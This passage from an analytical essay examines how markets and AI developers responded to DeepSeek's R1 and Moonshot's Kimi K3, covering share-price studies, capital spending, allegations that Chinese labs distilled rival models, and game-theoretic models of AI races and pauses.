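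The two sides disagreed about how likely a model like V3 was to appear even if frontier training had not become much cheaper than companies had planned for. Suppose everyone gave a 10% chance beforehand that training had become that much cheaper, and agreed that such a model had a 90% chance of appearing if it had. By Bayes' rule, someone who thinks the model had only a 10% chance of appearing otherwise has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises their estimate to 50%. Someone like Amodei, who might put that chance at 80%, has a ratio of 1.1 and raises their estimate to 11%.

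There was less disagreement about the significance of who had built the model. Amodei wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in cost, and he considered this geopolitically significant. The comparison with Sputnik fits this point best. American engineers knew in 1957 that a satellite was possible and were preparing their own, but they were surprised that the Soviet Union launched one first.

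Amodei also thought that people had reacted to the wrong model. He considered V3 the real innovation and said that Anthropic had noticed it in December. R1 seemed to him mostly to repeat what OpenAI had done with o1. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Amodei had left out R1-Zero and asked whether the big laboratories had already known that its method would work. Chen's remark suggests that OpenAI already knew at least part of this. If so, smaller laboratories learned the most from R1-Zero.

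### Why prices moved a week late

DeepSeek published V3's training cost in December, and Nvidia's shares fell a month later. If investors had reacted to all public information immediately, the cost alone could not have caused the fall. Even after R1's release on 20 January, a US market holiday, four trading days passed before the crash.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. A company's praise for its own model is weak evidence, because a company with a mediocre model would praise it too. R1's weights were public, so outsiders could test it within days, and their results were much harder to dismiss. These tests could confirm how good R1 was, but not what it had cost to train.

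Many investors may not have heard of DeepSeek before the last week of January. Google searches for the name in the United States climbed from 20 January and peaked on the 28th. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted posts about five families of AI models on the social network Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026. The release of R1 produced the highest peak in that period. Interest in DeepSeek then dropped to a low level and never came close to that peak again.

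Some investors may also have understood the news early but waited. Selling Nvidia shares in December would have paid off quickly only if others had sold soon afterwards. When the app became popular in late January, every investor could see that the others were now paying attention. The price data can't distinguish this explanation from slow learning, and both may be true.

### Who gained and who lost

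If AI had become cheaper, companies that use it should have gained while its suppliers lost. Zhao (2025) tested this in a preliminary paper, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, using 3,474 American companies that neither develop AI models nor make computer hardware. Zhao classed 733 of them as highly exposed to generative AI because their managers had mentioned it at least once in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024.

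Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, the abnormal returns of the exposed companies were 1.2 percentage points higher than those of the others. For the 733 companies together, that is about $200 billion, a third of Nvidia's loss. The difference was larger among small and young companies, which have less money for AI subscriptions, and among companies with more secrets to protect, which can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending their data to anyone.

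Zhao studied AI developers and hardware makers as a separate group, which had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The group includes Microsoft and Alphabet as well as many chip and computer makers, so the average can't show whether investors expected lower demand for chips or more competition between models.

On 21 January, within the same six days, OpenAI and its partners also announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. But exposed companies also did better from 24 to 28 January alone, which Stargate can't easily explain. A more serious problem is that all the companies share a single event. Two thirds of the companies in business services, which includes software, were in the exposed group. Investors who moved their money from chip makers to software companies that week would have produced much the same pattern, even if they hadn't considered open-weight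 models.

From March to July 2025, Zhao asked more than 900 listed Chinese companies about DeepSeek through official investor websites. Among those that answered, 23% said they had already deployed it and 32% said they planned to. A company might exaggerate in a public answer to investors, but these numbers suggest that many managers thought the model was worth trying.

In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, Li looked at the shares of 152 Chinese AI companies. The table shows their average abnormal returns, which depend heavily on which index is used to represent the market.

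| Companies | Market index | Up to 10 trading days after release | Up to 20 trading days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 152 | CSI 300 (large companies) | +5.9% | +3.6% |
| All 152 | CSI 1000 (smaller companies) | +1.1% | −4.2% |
| 38 in computing power | CSI 300 | +15.1% | +28.7% |
| 99 in applications | CSI 300 | +4.9% | −1.4% |

Li concludes that R1 had a significant positive effect, but the 20-day gain becomes a loss when the comparison group is smaller companies. Li's tests also appear to count each company once for every day in the window, so the ten-day result treats 152 companies as 1,672 observations. Counting each company once would reduce that result's t-statistic, a measure of how clearly an effect stands out from chance, from 15 to about 4.6. The t-statistic for the 20-day gain would fall from 9.7 to about 2.1, which is barely significant.

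Chinese investors seem to have reacted late as well. From five trading days before R1's release to five days after it, the average abnormal return was almost zero. That period ended on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell, and the Chinese markets then closed for the New Year holiday until 5 February. Most of the gains probably came after they reopened.

Chinese computing-power companies, such as makers of chips and servers, rose more than any other group. If investors had concluded only that AI needed less computing, these companies should have fallen along with Nvidia. Investors may have expected successful Chinese laboratories to buy more Chinese hardware, especially if export controls kept out American hardware. In that case, R1 was good news for Chinese chip makers and bad news for American ones for reasons that had little to do with the cost of training.

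### Why DeepSeek's later releases had less effect

DeepSeek kept releasing improved models throughout 2025, with new versions of V3 in March and R1 in May, then V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. None of these releases set off a fall in American chip shares like the one in January.

The March model, V3-0324, revealed nothing new about the cost of the original training run. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it with the same 671 billion parameters and 2.788 million chip-hours as the first V3. DeepSeek had improved the model's later training, which had used only a small part of those hours. In August, DeepSeek said that V3.1 used a number format suited to the next generation of Chinese chips, and shares in Chinese chip makers rose.

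The later models may have been important even though the market reacted weakly to them. Once investors believed that DeepSeek could build good models cheaply, they expected more of them. Share prices respond to the difference between what happens and what investors expected, so the first release in a series can move prices far more than a better one that follows. But investors would also have stayed calm later if they had overreacted in January. Nvidia's shares had passed their earlier peak by the end of June 2025, which fits both explanations.

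Amodei had called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, because companies had always used savings in training to build better models rather than buy fewer chips. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Investors who sold because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong, though sales might have grown even faster without DeepSeek.

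### R1 and Kimi K3 compared

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it. It came third in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Share prices fell again, and Taboga compares the two episodes. The table shows some of the price changes.

| Share or index | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
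|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as news about how cheaply companies could produce AI, which hurt chip makers, and K3 as news of one more credible supplier of frontier models, which hurt other developers. In the terms of strategic experimentation models, K3 was mainly a payoff externality, because rivals learned little about what was feasible but could now expect to earn less.

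The prices of the models themselves support this reading. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of text) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. K3 cost $15, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many more tokens to answer a question. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its whole set of tests with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it spent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

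Share prices also support it if we compare them with the Nasdaq 100 as a crude allowance for the general market. Nvidia underperformed the index by 14.0 percentage points after R1 but by only 1.5 after K3. Alphabet and Meta, which develop their own models, did worse relative to the index after K3 than after R1.

Other parts of the evidence fit less well. The Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them just as badly. The contrast between the two episodes therefore depends mostly on American companies and large Chinese ones like Alibaba, whose shares moved much less.

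Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper than K3. It cost $4.40 per million output tokens, and Artificial Analysis spent $712 testing it, less than a third of what it spent testing K3. If the news had been that one more supplier was charging the frontier price, the companies already charging that price should have lost the most. Contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5.0% and 1.8%. Few people trade these contracts, however, and their prices may be unreliable. Taboga attributes the small declines to the American companies' other strengths, such as loyal customers and products that bundle a model with other services.

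A simpler explanation is that K3 was about to replace Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Reports that Moonshot planned to sell shares in Hong Kong also appeared within days. Investors who had bought Zhipu or MiniMax to own part of a Chinese AI developer could now expect a third choice, and some may have sold shares so they could buy Moonshot's.

Taboga does not claim to have measured either release's effect. The July window coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The windows also differ in length, with one day of trading in January and two in July.

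Repeating Zhao's study for July 2026 could test Taboga's reading. If R1 was news about cost, companies that use AI should have gained much more from R1 than from K3, which saved them little. If they gained about as much both times, the January 2025 gains probably came from something the two releases had in common, such as an open-weight model near the frontier or investors moving money out of chip shares.

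## After a rival's release, did AI developers wait, copy or spend more?

People who accuse an AI company of free-riding may mean that it delayed its own research until others had shown what works, that it reused a method or open-weight model a rival had published, or that it distilled a rival's model. Only the delay is free-riding in the sense of the bandit models. Copying a breakthrough does no harm in Keller and colleagues' model, where the loss comes from too little experimentation beforehand.

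Copying and distilling still affect how much a company can gain by waiting. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of working. A company can test it now for 40 and earn 100 if it works, so its expected profit is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20. Or it can let a rival test the method and copy it for 10 if it works. By then the company will have lost customers and can earn only 40, so its expected profit from waiting is 0.6 × (40 − 10) = 18, and it should run the test itself. If it could catch up for 2 by distilling the rival's model, its expected profit from waiting would rise to 22.8, and it should wait.

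A company that copies a rival has not necessarily waited, because it may have been testing the same method when the rival succeeded. To find out whether it waited, we need to know what it was doing before then.

### Spending after R1

Some investors seem to have expected companies to hold back after R1. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, who thought shares had fallen because people now believed in being a "fast follower". If a follower could get most of the gains, it would not be worth spending ten times as much to be at the frontier. Trager added that nobody knew whether this was true.

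The largest American technology companies went ahead with their spending. Microsoft had said on 3 January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, the last trading day before Nvidia's shares crashed. Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, pointed out that both kept to their plans afterwards. In early February, Alphabet announced a budget of about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. The four budgets total roughly $320 billion, and the companies went on to spend about $90 billion more than that.

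| Year | Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $230 billion to $250 billion, depending on how one counts leases |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | about $725 billion (planned) |

The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from a *Financial Times* count made after the companies reported their first-quarter 2026 results. In China, Alibaba announced on 24 February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That was more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years.

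The encouragement effect probably didn't cause this rise. Meta and Alibaba might have hoped that others would build on their open-weight models and produce results they could use, but that doesn't explain why Amazon or Microsoft would build more data centres.

Fear of losing the race is a more plausible explanation. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that for Google the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said this six months before R1's release, so R1 may have strengthened the fear but didn't create it.

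Much of the spending also met demand unrelated to DeepSeek. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it lacked the capacity to serve all the customers who wanted its AI services. Goodrich noted that a company needs many chips to serve hundreds of millions of users, even if it can train its model with few. DeepSeek had to temporarily stop accepting new users after R1's release. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thought it had probably run out of computing power.

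These figures rule out a general cut in spending, but some companies may still have waited. Suppose growing demand would have raised a company's spending from 100 to 170, but the chance to copy its rivals led it to spend a tenth less than that. Its spending would still have risen to 153. Capital spending is also a poor measure of how many experiments the companies run, because they use their data centres to serve customers too.

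According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, AI laboratories use most of their computing budgets for experiments. This is true even of Zhipu and MiniMax, which together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic in 2025 but still spent much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. If they had been waiting for others to find out what works, they would probably have needed few experiments of their own. They may still have run fewer than they would have without rivals to learn from.

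### How soon rivals followed

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. Other developers have taken both more and less time to follow an advance:

| Advance | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 497 days |
| AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure | A small academic team, which came close | within 7 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
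| R1-Zero's training method, January 2025 | A Hong Kong university team, on a much smaller model | 5 days |

None of these followers matched the original in every respect. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* compares models on a set of unusual programming tasks. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that R1 had not fully caught up.

Epoch AI suggests that followers can be quick because of a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and another runner did so within weeks. In Choi's model of a race, a rival's success can encourage a follower in the same way. A laboratory that responds this way may have been waiting, or may already have been working on the problem with less effort.

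DeepSeek was already experimenting when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. In February, it had published the group-scoring method that it later used to train R1. It showed a first version of its reasoning model in November, only 69 days after o1-preview. News reports that OpenAI was working on reasoning had also appeared before September. DeepSeek may have put more effort into reasoning after seeing o1, but we can't tell from the dates whether it did.

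Other Chinese companies also released reasoning models too early to have copied R1. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* lists one that iFlytek launched on 15 January 2025, five days before R1, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, released the same day as R1. All of them could have learned from o1 that reasoning models were feasible, but OpenAI had not published its method.

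The Hong Kong team, by contrast, had DeepSeek's published method to work from. It trained a small open-weight model from Alibaba on only 8,000 mathematics problems, and the model's score on one standard set of problems rose from 52% to 77%. But five days is so short that the team may already have had similar work under way.

The leaders could copy from R1 as well. Goodrich expected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to apply DeepSeek's techniques on a much larger scale. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, copied DeepSeek's release strategy by making Ernie 4.5 open-weight, and gave DeepSeek as one of its reasons. OpenAI had announced a new reasoning model, o3-mini, in December, and Sam Altman said three days before R1's release that o3-mini would be out in a couple of weeks. *Brief analysis* nevertheless describes its release on 31 January as a response to R1.

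### How far behind the followers are

Measuring how far one group of developers trails another is harder than counting the days between two releases. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not clearly better than it. On average, that date was four months earlier, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

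This method counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good, given the uncertainty in the scores. If it must score higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so we could also describe the gap as that long.

The table lists these estimates and more recent ones. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The December estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the rest come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the study of its index.

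| Date of the estimate | Models and tests | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tests in five fields | 8 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
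| December 2026 | Chinese models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was as good as American models about two months older. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't prepare a model for, and concluded that V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing any results. *How far behind are open models* also compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become seven or eight, close to CAISI's figure.

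The most optimistic estimate for China measures the gap in test scores rather than in time. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3% on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15% early in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The Chinese model scored 81.1 and the American one 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. When good models all score above 80% on a test, their scores can't differ much, so a small gap can correspond to several months of progress.

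The lag also differs between tasks. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But K3 was further behind on cyber tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The test was preliminary, but it suggests that Amodei's estimate had not gone out of date as quickly as Axios implied.

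These estimates may all be too low, because the leading companies don't release everything they have. The gap may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and American efforts to stop distillation.

A lag of about half a year doesn't show whether developers are waiting for the leaders and then copying them. We would expect such a lag if they were, but developers who do all their own research with much less computing power would also trail the leaders. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

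### Accusations of distillation

OpenAI suggested on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this. Neither had published any confirmation a week later. DeepSeek denied that R1's success had depended on distillation.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. Anthropic complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and got round its ban on users in China, though it called distillation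 itself legitimate and widely used.

The accusations then grew. In June Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By October it was accusing seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures for four of them:

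| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked the core of this group to people at Moonshot. In October, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this report was based on anonymous sources and that nobody had published records to support it.

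In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. That week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By September US agencies were alleging that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024 to produce training data for R1, and that Moonshot had trained Kimi on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) quotes a Chinese intellectual property specialist who said the American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

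Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Ahmed reports that several of the Chinese laboratories dispute the claims. Alibaba did not answer when the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* asked for a comment in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to keep rivals from catching up. SenseTime was later among the seven companies that Anthropic accused. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found that researchers outside the dispute also thought the evidence against K3 was lacking, and some praised its technical innovations.

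Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own account records. Their numbers are specific enough to take seriously, but no outsider has checked them, and both companies compete with those they accuse. We also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much a model gained from them. The data allegedly taken from Fable 5, for example, would have had little time to have much effect on K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later.

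Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much a laboratory can gain from distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The training used around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It roughly guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach a given level of performance with several times less computing power. If the saving is threefold, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as if it had three tenths. It would still have to train its model by trial and error to make it good at reasoning in general.

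*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to make up for a shortage of computing power. If this is right, they have reason to distil even while doing as much of their own research as their chips allow. The accusations of distillation, even if all true, are therefore not evidence that these companies waited.

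We may learn more when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that others extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. If Chinese developers depended on that data, their lag should now grow. But *The Information*'s sources said the developers had turned to OpenAI instead, and export controls could also increase the lag.

### What governments did after R1

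American and Chinese officials reacted to R1 within days, but many of the measures that people connect with it were already under way.

| Date | Measure | Connection with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI safety | None, since R1 came out the same day |
| 20 January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, meets China's premier, Li Qiang | The government had invited Liang before R1's success |
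| 21 January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce the Stargate data centres at the White House | None |
| January 2025 | China announces a national AI investment fund, and the Bank of China promises up to $134 billion in loans to the industry | The timing is close, but plans of this size take longer than a few days |
| 24 January 2025 | The US Navy bars its staff from using DeepSeek | Named DeepSeek and gave security and ethical reasons |
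| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping meets business leaders | Liang was among them |
| April 2025 | The United States requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Members of Congress had asked for limits after R1 |
| July 2025 | The United States agrees to allow H20 sales again | No clear connection |

On 27 January Trump named DeepSeek, calling its rise "a wake-up call" for American industry. Sacks said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, but he was defending a decision Trump had already made. Meyer quotes an analyst who expected the government to spend more on AI research because of R1, and a political scientist who thought the scale of investment would only grow.

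The licence requirement for the H20 is the measure most likely to have been caused by R1. The H20 was the most advanced chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence. Goodrich says members of both parties called for restrictions on the chip after R1, because it was good at running models for users. But Nvidia said the government's stated reason for the rule was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Even if R1 did lead to the rule, the government reversed it three months later.

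Goodrich considered DeepSeek an outlier in China, with no strong ties to the government, and expected the Communist Party to watch it closely from then on. Liang's presence at Xi's meeting shows that the leadership had noticed the company. But China had been supporting AI for years and would probably have kept expanding that support without R1.

By 2026, American officials were naming Chinese developers much more directly. In July some members of the Trump administration wanted to put the makers of Chinese models on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using those models, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. When the US agencies made their allegations about R1 and Kimi, they recommended that American companies get better at detecting distillation and share what they learn.

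### How to tell learning from competition

Hodgson could estimate free-riding among oil companies because he knew which company had drilled each block and when. None of the work on AI developers described above fits a model of strategic experimentation to their decisions in this way. Nobody could yet tell from the public data how much of a developer's response to a rival's release came from learning from it and how much came from fear of losing customers to it.

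To separate the two, a researcher would need to know how much computing power each laboratory gave to each method, week by week. The researcher could then sort laboratories by whether a rival's success told them anything about their own work and whether it threatened their business. Suppose the average changes in computing power after a success were as follows:

| | Rival sells to the same customers | Rival sells to different customers |
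|---|---|---|
| Rival's method would work for the laboratory | +30% | +20% |
| Rival's method would not work for the laboratory | +12% | +5% |

The 5% in the last cell reflects whatever affects everyone, such as a new chip. Learning alone would then account for 15 percentage points and competition alone for 7. The remaining 3 points in the first cell would come from the two acting together. These numbers are invented, but Krieger's study of drug trials made much the same comparison with real data.

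Even this would only measure how laboratories react to a rival's success, but free-riding happens before anyone knows the result. To detect it, a researcher would have to check whether a laboratory cuts its own work on a method when it learns that a rival has started on it, as oil companies drilled less after the government licensed nearby blocks to others. The researcher would need to know when each laboratory heard about its rivals' projects and how likely it thought they were to succeed. Any internal forecasts that managers recorded at the time would help.

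Comparing how other laboratories responded to o1 and R1 could show what kind of information they needed from a rival. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 but kept its method secret, while DeepSeek published R1's method in January 2025. If laboratories mostly needed to know that reasoning models were feasible, they should have moved researchers and chips to reasoning after o1, or after R1 if they needed the method. Annual spending totals are too coarse for this comparison, because the two releases were only 130 days apart.

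## Does making progress more visible slow a race or speed it up?

A company that could look inside a rival's laboratory might learn how capable the rival's unreleased AI systems are, that the rival has stopped developing them, or that one of them has caused an accident. Researchers have modelled all three kinds of news, mostly in races where the technology is dangerous as well as valuable. In some bandit games, hiding results led to more experimentation because players didn't see each other's failures. In most of the models below, though, the players already know the technology is feasible and must decide how much risk to take to get ahead.

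### Seeing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

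A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If each knows only its own capability *x*, its safety level in equilibrium is *x*/2, so weak teams take more risks. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety. The table uses these rules to calculate the risk of disaster:

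| Capabilities of the two teams | Each team knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 55% | 20% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Making both teams' capabilities public makes the close race much more dangerous and the unequal one safer. It raises the average risk here, but not always. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, it lowers the average risk from 56%, when each team knows only its own capability, to 42%.

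Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest, and would be zero in the example, when teams don't even know their own capability. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. That assumption is a poor description of companies that already sell advanced models and can test them.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A state that leads by *d* in the score wins with probability

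1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance of winning is 52% if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. In the paper's main example, making capabilities public increases the risk only if *m* is above about 6. In a less decisive race, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting safety, so the benefit of discovering a large gap matters more. Nobody has measured how decisive the race between AI developers is.

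Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was far behind and quickly built more of its own. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months later, in January 1958. In the paper, the missiles are an example of private information and a large gap, and Sputnik is an example of public information and a small gap. But in both cases the United States sped up because it thought it was behind, so these examples are weak evidence about the effect of publicity itself.

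In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, and find that the risk is higher in those races, regardless of what the states know about each other.

### Seeing a rival stop

Players in those models choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does next. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask when two firms would stop without an enforceable agreement.

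Both firms in their model develop the technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing at the frontier, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms know the disaster rate, which is the chance of such a disaster per year, and it doesn't fall as the technology advances.

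Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If two firms are level and one stops, the other will continue only if its profit would grow faster than the disaster rate. Once that is no longer so, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. This point is therefore an upper bound on how far the technology advances in any equilibrium. The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop.

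For example, suppose a firm's potential revenue grows by 5% for each year of its own progress, and a firm that is a year ahead gets to keep 57% of its potential revenue instead of 50%. The disaster rate starts at 2% a year and grows by 30% a year. Using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, and treating all growth as continuous, we get:

| Point at which development ends | Disaster rate at that point | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
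|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 5% a year | 3.1 | 10% |
| Lower bound | 10% a year | 5.4 | 23% |
| Upper bound | 20% a year | 7.7 | 45% |

If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the disaster rate reached 5%, because progress by both leaves their shares unchanged and gains them only the 5% growth in revenue. But each firm acting alone also hopes to gain a larger share. In this example, even perfect visibility leaves the chance of disaster at more than twice what would be best for the firms themselves.

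If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind until the other notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm learns what its rival is doing after only a short delay, then under some further conditions the firms always stop eventually, though they may go past the upper bound. Each would like to stop second, because it can earn a little more after its rival stops. But that advantage lasts only until the firm notices that its rival has stopped, while the danger grows for as long as both continue. When the delay is short, the expected overshoot therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

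### When a rival may never stop

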